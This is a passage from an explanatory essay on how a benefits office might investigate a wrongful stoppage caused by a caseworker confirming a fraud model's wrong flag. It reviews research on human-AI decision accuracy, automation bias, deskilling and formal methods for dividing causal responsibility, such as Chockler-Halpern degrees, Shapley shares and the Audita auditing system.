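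Reviewers who know they are being tested may behave differently. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not why, which could have made them more careful than usual. Frequent errors also put people on guard. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set in the mammography experiment and half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study, so reviewers who rarely meet an error at work might do worse than the participants in either study. Planted errors should therefore be rare. If each caseworker met two a day among 210 flags, five caseworkers would meet 50 in a working week.

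Once staff hear about a complaint, they will check dates of birth for a month, so results from before the complaint are much better evidence of whether the reviewer could have caught the error. If there are none, the office could plant a different error of similar difficulty, such as a wage record from the wrong tax year. Staff should know that the office plants errors from time to time, but not when. If managers discipline people for missing a single planted error, staff will start warning each other about the planted files.

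### Blind review by peers

Planted errors show how people handle similar files. To test the disputed file itself, the office can extend the outcome-blind check on user 17's conduct from one colleague to a group of peers. The peers should review the file among ordinary ones, on the original screen and at the normal pace, and confirm or clear each flag. Asking them what they would have done is likely to produce a more flattering answer.

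The peers must not know the outcome because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. An investigator who knows that W-208 belonged to somebody else will notice the mismatched date of birth at once. For user 17, the date was one detail behind a link in one of that day's 210 claims. People find it hard to set such knowledge aside when asked, so the office should choose peers who never had it.

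An office with enough staff can measure how much knowing the outcome affects judgment. Suppose 6 of 20 peers who know nothing about the case clear the flag. Another 20 are told that the claimant was eligible, and 15 of them say they would have cleared it. The gap between 30% and 75% suggests how much an investigator who knows the outcome might overestimate what user 17 should have seen. The 30% figure is the one to use, though with only 20 people its 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%.

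A single peer's opinion is weak evidence, because competent people disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 actions by AI agents. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Benefit claims may have clearer answers, but an inquiry should not rest on one colleague's statement that they would have cleared the flag.

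Peers can also share bad habits. If everyone in the office confirms flags without reading them, a blind review will make user 17's conduct look normal. A second group should therefore review the file with no time limit and every document open. Their decisions show what the evidence supported, which gives the inquiry a standard that doesn't depend on the office's habits.

### When the result points to the reviewer or the employer

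The most informative comparison is between what peers do under the original conditions and what they do when the office changes one of them.

| Peers under the original conditions | Peers after one change | Where this points |
|---|---|---|
| Most catch the error | No change needed | The reviewer |
| Most miss it | Most catch it with more time | Whoever set the workload |
| Most miss it | Most catch it on a clearer screen | Whoever designed or approved the screen |
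| Most miss it | Most catch it after training on the current model | Whoever was responsible for training |
| Most notice it but confirm anyway | Most clear the flag when they need no signature | Whoever wrote the override policy |
| Most miss it | Most still miss it, even with unlimited time | The model, the data, and whoever relied on review to catch such errors |

The test can detect the problem with the override policy only if peers note any doubts as they work. Otherwise, a caseworker who saw the mismatch and gave up looks the same as one who never saw it.

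None of these results settles user 17's case alone. A catch rate of 80% means one competent person in five would have missed the error, so a single miss is weak evidence of carelessness. The evidence is stronger if user 17 also missed far more planted errors than colleagues did, or if the log shows that user 17 never opened a wage record when others routinely did. A low catch rate doesn't excuse a caseworker who noticed the mismatch and confirmed the flag to save time, although the rules that made clearing flags so slow would still count against the office.

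The employer's responsibility also grows when it learns that caseworkers are missing errors. If managers receive a report that caseworkers catch 30% of wrong flags, and they don't change the workload, the screen or the rules, they can't say after the next wrongful stoppage that they were relying on the caseworker to prevent it.

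## Measuring the effect of the model on the reviewer

If most caseworkers miss a planted error, the error may be hard to see, or the flag may have led them to overlook it. Peer review and planted errors can't separate these explanations because everyone who takes part sees the flag, so the office also has to know what similar caseworkers decide without it.

### Why separate error rates don't predict the pair's

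Suppose the fraud model alone is wrong on 10% of claims, and caseworkers who never see its output are wrong on 6%. Together they might do better than either alone, since each could catch the other's mistakes. If their errors were independent and the pair erred only when both were wrong, the pair would err on 0.6% of claims (10% × 6%).

The model's errors and the caseworkers' errors can't be assumed to be independent, because difficult claims tend to be difficult for both. Nor can caseworkers be assumed to settle disagreements with the model correctly, because they don't know which of them is right. Suppose that out of 2,000 claims, the model is wrong on 200 and unaided caseworkers on 120, including 30 that both get wrong. Caseworkers who settled every disagreement correctly would make only those 30 errors. If they settled every one wrongly, they would make 290: the shared 30, the 170 that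 only the model gets wrong, and the 90 that only caseworkers get wrong. Their error rate with the model could therefore be anywhere from 1.5% to 14.5%, even though the separate error rates are the same.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a theorem about joint decisions, assuming that whenever the human and the AI agree, the final decision follows their shared judgement. Together they are more accurate than either alone only if each is right in more than half of the disagreements where its view prevails.

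A model's effect on the people using it can vary between tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) summarises an experiment in which an AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help they scored 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone.

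### Deciding the same claims three ways

To measure the model's effect, the office needs the same claims decided by the model alone, by staff without its output, and by staff with it. The office could take 2,000 closed claims whose correct outcomes were established by full investigation and run the model on all of them. Two caseworkers would then decide each claim separately, one with the model's flag and score and one without.

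The office assigns caseworkers to the two groups at random, so any difference in skill or care between the groups is due to chance. Both groups have the same workload, documents and rules. As with first judgements, the sample has to include unflagged claims, so that the office can detect payments to fraudulent claimants as well as wrongful stoppages.

| Claims | Errors by the model alone | Errors by staff without its output | Errors by staff with its output |
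|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong (200) | 200 | 30 | 140 |
| Model right (1,800) | 0 | 90 | 40 |
| All (2,000) | 200 | 120 | 180 |

The model's output causes a net 110 errors (140 − 30) on claims the model gets wrong and prevents a net 50 (90 − 40) on claims it gets right, so caseworkers make 60 more errors with the output than without it. These figures are net because the output may help some caseworkers and mislead others on the same kind of claim, and the table shows only the difference.

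Human review improves on the model, with 180 errors against the model's 200, but staff would make even fewer errors if the office hid the model's output from them. An office that had never tested its staff without the model would not know this, and would conclude from the drop in errors that human review was working.

In this example, a wrong output from the model adds 0.55 errors per claim and a right one removes about 0.028, so showing the output to the reviewer would reduce total errors only if the model were wrong on fewer than about 5% of claims. A more accurate model might not get below that rate as easily as the arithmetic suggests, because its remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

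### The chance that the output caused an error

An inquiry into one wrongful stoppage has to establish how likely it is that the caseworker would have decided correctly without the wrong output. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls this the probability of necessity, the chance that an event would not have occurred without its suspected cause, given that both occurred.

Staff who saw a wrong output made 140 errors. Staff who decided the same 200 claims without it made 30. At most 30 of the 140 errors would therefore have happened anyway:

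probability of necessity ≥ (140 − 30)/140 = 110/140 ≈ 79%

This is a lower bound because a wrong output can occasionally prevent an error. For example, a flag might show an earnings figure so implausible that a caseworker opens a record they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose this happens on 10 of the 30 claims that unaided staff get wrong. Then 20 of the 140 errors would have happened anyway, and the output caused the other 120, or 86%. The table is compatible with anything from 79%, if wrong outputs never prevent an error, to 100%, if they prevent all 30. With samples of this size, chance alone could also move the lower bound to anywhere from about 70% to 85%, even if every decision is treated as independent.

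Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, show that the lower bound on the probability that a treatment caused a given harm can rise when investigators divide the cases into types. In their example, a treatment raises the rate of harm from 10% to 40% in half the population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other half. Although the overall rate falls from 45% to 25%, the treatment causes at least 60% of the harms that treated people suffer. A model that reduces an office's total errors can likewise cause most of the errors that remain.

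The 79% describes the 140 errors as a group and does not identify which ones the output caused. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with a woman who took a cholesterol drug for three years and developed diabetes. Data on other patients can show how much the drug raises the risk. But nobody can observe the same woman without the drug, so the data can't show whether she would have avoided diabetes.

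The figure also depends on which class an investigator chooses. Suppose 60 of the 200 wrong outputs involved somebody else's wage record, as claim 4471 did. Staff erred on 50 of these with the output and on 2 without it, so the bound for this class is 48/50, or 96%. On the other 140 claims, staff erred on 90 with the output and on 28 without it, so the bound is 69%. An investigator should choose the narrowest class that is relevant to the disputed claim and still contains enough cases, and should do so before seeing the results.

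Evidence about the individual can then count for more than evidence about the class. User 17 entered "Eligible, but ask about the earnings" seconds before the flag appeared. The note is direct evidence of what the caseworker thought of the claim at that point, but it doesn't prove how they would have decided it after asking about the earnings.

Some courts have used the same arithmetic. Zhang and Miao's paper cites a 2004 case in California over silicone breast implants, in which a federal court required evidence that exposure had at least doubled the risk. Without confounding, a doubled risk implies a probability of necessity of at least 50%. Because the risk ratio gives only a lower bound on this probability, a claimant can fail a doubling test even when the exposure probably did cause the harm. In the benefits example, the wrong output multiplies the risk of error by 4.7.

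Managers deciding whether to keep showing the output need a different number, the share of correct unaided decisions that would become wrong if staff saw it. Unaided staff got 170 of the 200 claims right, and at least 110 of those decisions, about 65%, would go wrong with the output shown.

### Where reviewers help and where they hurt

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

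On this evidence, the benefits example is an unlucky case, because its caseworkers are more accurate than the model and the output would be expected to help them on average. But the experiments varied widely, and an average that includes hotel reviews and bird pictures can't replace testing the office's own staff.

The pattern is the same with more recent AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data are probably wrong. A bigger weakness is that only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this research lacks one of the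 three columns in the table above.

Reports can leave out facts as basic as who could see the AI's output. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teams and found that only 20 specified this.

Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's. In each of these, the clinicians' first diagnoses had been slightly or clearly more accurate than the AI's. In the other four, the AI was more accurate. Clinicians still improved on their first diagnoses, but when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own diagnosis, they were wrong more often than right. For knee scans, they were right in 202 such cases and wrong in 238.

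Large effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved their estimates towards its predictions, but on average their accuracy did not improve. It rose when the AI was highly confident and fell when the AI was uncertain. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

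The researchers traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which by itself would only have limited the AI's benefit. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, and so counted some of the evidence twice. A caseworker makes the same mistake by reading an earnings total and then treating a flag based on that total as separate evidence.

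Radiologists improved when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. This suggests that a reviewer is most useful when they have information the model lacks. The best-known field study of people overriding faulty scores is consistent with this.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decided which calls to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20 and needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Among calls displayed with scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but about 30% of the rest. Staff were often right to investigate these underestimated cases, since more than half of those they investigated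 led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled as requiring investigation, and 57% of those labelled that way only because of the fault. The difference shows that they noticed something was wrong, but they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. The need for a supervisor's signature made these errors harder to correct, as it does in the benefits office.

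Hotline staff could also look up the original records, and they had experience making decisions without the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, though a retrospective study can't test whether either did. The study shows that people can resist a wrong score, but it didn't compare staff with and without a score on the same calls, so it doesn't show how many errors the scores caused.

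A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came closer to the full comparison. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw an algorithm's recommendation in randomly chosen cases. Each case could be decided only once, and a judge who sets bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that random assignment still makes it possible to estimate the difference in error rates between the judge with and without the recommendation, and gives a range for the algorithm alone. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not measurably change accuracy. The algorithm alone did worse, partly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended.

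These averages don't show how the output affected a particular caseworker. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that years of experience, specialism and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict how AI would affect each of 140 radiologists.

### Effects that build up over time

A comparison made in the model's first month may no longer hold two years later, because staff get used to the model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They might have learned that the flags were usually right, or stopped checking them.

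An office can distinguish these explanations if it knows which flags were wrong. Suppose that of every 1,000 flags, 100 are wrong, and caseworkers reject 300 in the first year and 120 in the second. If the rejected flags include 80 wrong ones in both years, caseworkers have learned to accept good flags without getting worse at spotting wrong ones. If that number drops from 80 to 30, a run of correct outputs has made them less careful.

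Staff may also lose the skill to decide alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study had no control group, so differences in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop.

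A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Among the experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a growth of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. A modest loss is still possible, but probably not one as large as the Polish study suggests. The doctors still carried out every examination themselves, so it is much less certain that caseworkers who check hundreds of flags a day would keep their skills to the same degree.

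When staff lose skill, the model's influence can look smaller than it is. Suppose that after three years unaided staff err on 70 of the 200 difficult claims instead of 30, while staff who see the model's output still err on 140. The lower bound falls from 79% to 50%, although nothing has improved. The model now contributes to some errors because it has weakened the skills of the people who check it. An office should therefore keep the results of its first comparison and measure later ones against them.

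Retraining on caseworkers' decisions can also hide errors from the provider. Suppose the model produces 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong, and caseworkers confirm all the right ones and 70 of the wrong ones. If the provider treats every confirmed flag as proven fraud, the model appears to be 97% accurate instead of 90%, and the next version learns from those 70 mistakes. As caseworkers defer more, the apparent accuracy rises further, which gives them more reason to defer. To break this loop, the provider has to train and test the model on claims whose outcome somebody established without seeing the flag.

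### When no comparison without the model exists

Most offices will ask these questions only after a harm, when every caseworker has been using the model for months. If the office introduced the model in stages, it can compare teams that already had it with teams that were still waiting for it. Suppose the error rate rose from 6% to 9% in teams with the model and from 6% to 7% in teams without it over the same months. The model probably accounts for two points of the three-point rise, and something else, perhaps a change in the benefit rules, for the other point.

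This works best if the office chose the order of teams at random. If managers started with the most enthusiastic team or the one with the largest backlog, the groups' error rates may already have been diverging, which earlier data should show. Investigators can also run the original version of the model on the waiting teams' claims to find out which outputs would have been wrong, so that they can fill in all three columns of the table.

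System outages offer a smaller version of the same comparison. When the model is down for a morning, caseworkers decide claims without it, and investigators can later run the model on those claims. But outages caused by heavy traffic will fall on busy days, and staff may put difficult claims aside until the system returns. Investigators should compare each outage with similar mornings when the model was working, and include the postponed claims. A few hours of claims will rarely produce enough wrong outputs from the model for a firm estimate.

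If the office already records reviewers' first judgements on a random sample, those records are usually more informative than outages. In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, 21 doctors assessed video clips of growths in the bowel. When a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor switched to the wrong answer in 540 of 1,494 cases (36%). When the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the right answer in 827 of 1,078 cases (77%).

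People also change their minds just because they look again. As a rough guide to how often, doctors in the same data switched to a wrong answer in 173 of the 6,637 cases (2.6%) where they and the AI had both been right at first. A second look therefore explains little of the 36%, although it might explain more on harder cases. An office that relies on first judgements should make the same check.

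If the office has no staged introduction, useful model outages or judgements recorded before staff saw the output, it can hide the output on a random one in 50 claims. Five caseworkers who each handle 210 claims a day would together decide 21 a day without the output, reaching 2,000 in about 19 weeks. Because staff have already worked with the model, these decisions would show what they can do without it now rather than what they could do before it arrived. To protect claimants, a second caseworker could check each of these claims with the output visible before any payment stops.

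## Calculating shares of responsibility

An inquiry may find that the model was defective, that the caseworker was careless, and that each fault made the other more harmful. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate how much of the harm to attribute to each. On the same facts, these methods can give the caseworker a score of 1, a share of 44%, or no responsibility at all.

### Degrees of responsibility

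Most of these methods start from a structural causal model, which lists the things that affected an outcome and gives a rule for how each depends on the others. A simple one for the benefits office has three variables: whether the fraud model flagged the claim, whether the caseworker confirmed the flag, and whether payments stopped. Its main rule is that payments stop only if the first two both happen. To find out what would have happened if the caseworker had cleared the flag, an investigator changes that variable and works out the rest from the rules.

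Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use such models to grade causes. They ask whether an act was decisive, meaning that changing it alone would have changed the outcome. If it was not, they count the fewest other things that would have to change before it became decisive, and call this number k:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Anything that was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any single vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

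On claim 4471, the flag and the confirmation were both decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Suppose another office stops payments if either the model flags a claim or a caseworker reports it, and both happen. Removing the flag would then change the outcome only if the report were also removed, so the flag and the report each have a degree of 1/2.

These degrees can add up to more than 1 because they are not percentages of a whole. The two on claim 4471 add up to 2, and the matching service that supplied the wrong wage record would also get 1, bringing the total to 3. Adding more parties doesn't reduce anyone's degree, so a high degree for the caseworker isn't evidence that the others contributed little.

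The degree also depends on how much detail the causal model includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A model that records only who threw gives each of them 1/2, because either rock would have broken the bottle. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy gets 0 and Suzy gets 1. Suzy gets 1/2 instead if the investigator rules out a case in which Billy throws and misses, because he never misses. The office would face the same choice if a second system had been about to stop the claimant's payments for another reason.

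*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. This match makes the measure easier to explain, but it is weak evidence that the measure is fair, because people also tend to put extra blame on a human who works with a machine.

### Beliefs and the cost of acting differently

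The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

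A caseworker who believes that one flag in 20 is wrong has a degree of blame of 0.05 for a wrongful stoppage. If the caseworker did not read an office warning that half of all flags based on wage records were wrong, the investigator has to decide whether to use the caseworker's actual beliefs or the beliefs they should have had, which would raise the degree of blame to 0.5. Chockler and Halpern's formula can be used with either, and they note that different legal theories use each.

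Their definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the other actions open to them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the alternatives and what each would have cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame Bob for Tom's death, although Bob could have prevented it. Their formula compares what the person did with an alternative:

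blameworthiness = (added chance of harm) × (N − added cost of the alternative)/N

The added chance of harm is how much more likely the person believed harm was if they acted as they did than if they took the alternative. If the alternative would have cost less, the added cost counts as zero. If there were several alternatives, the investigator uses the one that gives the highest result. N must be greater than the cost of the most expensive option, and a larger N reduces the effect of cost on the result.

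Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 50% chance that the claimant is eligible. Confirming the flag then carries a 50% chance of a wrongful stoppage, while clearing it carries none but takes six minutes of paperwork. If N is 10 minutes, the caseworker's blameworthiness is 0.5 × 4/10, or 0.2. If N is 60 minutes, it is 0.5 × 54/60, or 0.45. The facts are the same in both calculations, but the six minutes excuse less when N is larger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. The formula also leaves out why clearing a flag takes so long, so the manager who wrote the paperwork rule needs a separate assessment.

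Judging people one at a time can leave nobody with much blame for a harm they caused together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a lake with 100 fishermen, where all the fish will die if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that holding back would change nothing, and overfishes. The formula gives each of them a blame score close to zero. Caseworkers could reason the same way if they all expected a colleague to confirm any flag they cleared.

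Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to assess the group first. They estimate how much its members could have reduced the risk together, allowing for the difficulty of coordinating. Caseworkers who could easily have complained jointly about their targets would have a higher group score than caseworkers who had never met. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's score among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory.

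### Shapley shares

The same method can divide a risk. Suppose the office runs closed claims through the defective model and a repaired one, has caseworkers review the results carefully or carelessly, and finds these risks of a wrongful stoppage:

| | Careful review | Careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 1% | 2% |
| Defective model | 3% | 9% |

The two faults together add 8 percentage points to the risk. Careless review alone adds 1 point, and the defective model alone adds 2. The remaining 5 points are the interaction effect.

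The Shapley value introduces the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds. If the model's defect comes first, it adds 2 points and careless review then adds 6. If careless review comes first, it adds 1 point and the defect then adds 7:

model's share = (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5 points

reviewer's share = (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 points

The model accounts for about 56% of the added risk, and the reviewer for about 44%. Neither share includes the 1% risk that remains when nobody is at fault. These are shares of causal responsibility, so they don't show that the reviewer deserves 44% of the blame.

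Each party's share is the effect of its fault alone plus half of the interaction. No measurement supports that equal split, and other rules divide the same 5 points differently.

| Who is assigned the interaction | Model | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Half each (Shapley) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Both, in proportion to their separate effects | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Whoever acted last | 2 | 6 |
| Whoever acted first | 7 | 1 |
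| Nobody | 2 | 1 |

Friedenberg and Halpern defend the Shapley value by proposing three conditions for a fair division. The shares must add up to the whole, they must not depend on the parties' names, and a party that contributes at least as much to every possible group must not receive a smaller share. They cite Young's 1985 proof that only the Shapley value meets all three.

The last condition rules out the proportional split. Suppose careless review alone added 2 points instead of 1, while the model's defect still added 2 points alone and 7 on top of careless review. The proportional split would cut the model's share from 5.3 to 4.5, although the defect did as much damage as before. That seems a good reason to prefer the Shapley value, but someone who thinks responsibility is a comparison between parties could accept the cut.

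One can also reject the requirement that shares add up to the whole. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some group wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. On this view, the office should report 2 points for the model, 1 for the reviewer and 5 for the combination. This version is also the most useful for managers because it shows that correcting either fault would remove most of the added risk.

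Courts may still need to divide responsibility between the parties. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to lawsuits in which the damage each party did depended on what earlier parties had done. The results fitted some past judgments well. A caseworker who acts on a model's flag is in a similar position to a later party in these lawsuits.

A Shapley share can distinguish between parties that have the same degree of responsibility. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that Chockler and Halpern's degree considers only the smallest group that could have changed the outcome. Suppose a stoppage could have been avoided only if the data team had marked a wage record as doubtful and at least one of two caseworkers had then acted on the mark. All three parties have a degree of 1/2. But the stoppage could not have been avoided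 without the data team, so its Shapley share is larger, at 2/3 compared with 1/6 for each caseworker.

Each party's share also depends on which parties the investigator lists. Suppose the review was careless only because a manager set an impossible target and the caseworker accepted it without complaint. If the investigator lists the manager separately, the model's share falls from 4.5 to 3.7 points, and the caseworker and the manager get 2.2 each. The caseworker's share drops by more than a third, although their conduct is the same. Leaving the manager off the list moves more than half of the manager's share to the caseworker and the rest to the model.

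Sampling error also makes the shares uncertain. If the office tested 2,000 claims under each of the four conditions, the 95% interval for the interaction would run from about 3.4 to 6.6 points. The model's share could then range from 3.7 to 5.3 and the reviewer's from 2.7 to 4.3. These ranges overlap too much for an inquiry to put much weight on which party has the larger share.

### Comparison with a human working alone

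Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that the Shapley value can put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task. They propose sorting errors into types instead. An error is avoidable if a human deciding alone would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise. They also ask whether the AI referred the case to the human, which they call flagging. (This has nothing to do with flagging a claim as fraudulent.)

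| Type of error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism |
| Inevitable, not referred | The AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism |
| Inevitable, referred | The human who made the decision |

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold the AI responsible for an inevitable error if it didn't refer the case, even though the human would also have got it wrong. They argue that a responsible AI system should always consider asking for help, and they judge it by that standard rather than by whether asking would have changed the outcome. Their argument is therefore partly about duty, although they express it in causal terms.

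The method was tested on software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and refers uncertain cases to a human. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors on cases that the AI had not referred, and 2 on cases that it had. The method therefore attributes 156 of the 158 errors to the AI and the designers of the referral mechanism. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia cases it found with the share of its positive diagnoses that were right, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the human alone.

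However, the "human" in the experiment was a second, stronger neural network, not a doctor. It could not get tired or be misled by the first network's output. The experiment therefore tests whether the AI referred the right cases, but it can't show how to divide responsibility when a reviewer follows bad advice.

The categories have the same gap. Suppose user 17, the caseworker, would have cleared the claimant but was swayed by the flag and confirmed it. The error is avoidable, so the method attributes it to the AI and to a referral mechanism that failed to send the case to a human. But the office's system did refer the case, and the caseworker decided it. Such cases need their own category, in which the investigator examines how the flag influenced the caseworker and whether the caseworker should have resisted that influence.

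Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also reduce the blame for adopting an AI system if the system saves effort. An office could use this to excuse extra wrongful stoppages by pointing to the staff time it had saved. The formula doesn't distinguish between the office, which keeps the savings, and the claimants, who bear the losses.

Other researchers have tried to account for one party's influence on another. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) measures the part of an AI action's effect that passes through a clinician who can override the AI. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a series of decisions. In a simulated case of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a clinician followed an AI's recommendation and the treatment failed. The researchers estimate that overriding the AI at one step would have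 given an 82% chance of success. About 46% of the override's effect would have come from what the AI and the clinician did afterwards, and the rest from changes in the patient's condition.

This is closer to how a flag works, because it treats the human's later decisions as partly a result of earlier ones. But several causal models can fit the same records and give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues have to add an assumption to choose between them, and the records can't confirm it. Their simulation supplied a complete causal model, which a benefits office won't have.

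### Audita

Du and Chen combine several of these ideas in Audita, their auditing system, which produces a finding in four steps:

1. **Record.** Each party signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states what each message is meant to bring about. Hash chains and similar techniques protect the record.
2. **Production test.** The system checks whether the intended effect occurred and contributed to the harm. It drops a stop order that the payment system rejected, for example, because that order can't have stopped anything.
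3. **Grading.** It gives each remaining cause a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree. As before, the degrees need not add up to 1.
4. **Replay.** It runs the events again without the suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the harm becomes less likely.

The result has separate entries for duty, breach, causation and harm, which are the elements of a negligence claim. A caseworker who confirmed a flag without reading it, but whose stop order never went through, breached a duty but caused no harm. One who confirmed a wrong flag while following every rule helped cause the harm without breaching a duty. Audita calls a party culpable only if it both breached a duty and caused harm, which is an advantage over methods that produce a single number.

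Du and Chen prove several guarantees, assuming that the system can rerun every component exactly, that all influence between the parties passes through the record, and that nobody steals a signing key. One is that a party that met its registered duties can never be found culpable, even if others arrange events so that it actually becomes a cause. In simulations, dishonest insiders made an innocent party a cause in all 600 incidents, and Audita found that party culpable in none of them.

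Deleting evidence cannot produce an unqualified finding of no responsibility either. Suppose either of two commands was enough to cause the harm, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If somebody deletes the record of one, the system gives the other a range from 1/2 to 1 and reports what is missing and who wrote it.

They also prove that when an auditor has only the record and honest mistakes are possible, no standard can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. A caseworker whose honest mistake causes harm will be either cleared or caught, depending on the standard.

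In tests on AI agents that solved maths problems together, Du and Chen measured how far each method's results were from the correct degrees of responsibility, with 0 as a perfect score. Audita scored 0.159 without seeing the right answers. Shapley shares scored 0.223, and a language model that named a single culprit scored 0.589. With the smallest AI model tested, however, Shapley shares did better than Audita, scoring 0.041 against 0.111.

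On simulated robot accidents, Audita scored 0, the best possible score. It also assigned no blame in 300 accidents where no one was at fault, while language models assigned blame in every one.

These comparisons favour Audita because Du and Chen defined the correct answers using duties and Chockler–Halpern degrees, the same things Audita calculates. Shapley shares measure something else, so they score lower. On existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent in 41% of cases, compared with 41% to 51% for language models. All the evidence comes from software and simulations.

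In the maths tests, Du and Chen planted single faults, yet 95% to 98% of the failures had two causes, the agent that made the mistake and the agent with a duty to combine everyone's answers correctly. The second agent would have prevented the failure by performing its duty. By the same reasoning, an office that gives caseworkers a duty to catch every wrong flag makes them a cause of nearly every wrongful stoppage, whether or not they have time to perform that duty.

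The choice of duties therefore largely determines who is culpable. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the culpability findings changed in about 70% of incidents. If a benefits office registered a duty for caseworkers to open every wage record but no duty for managers to set a workable target, Audita could find the caseworkers culpable but never the managers. The guarantee for people who follow the rules would then protect the people who wrote them. Audita also can't replay the caseworker's decision.

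### How much of the choice is the reviewer's

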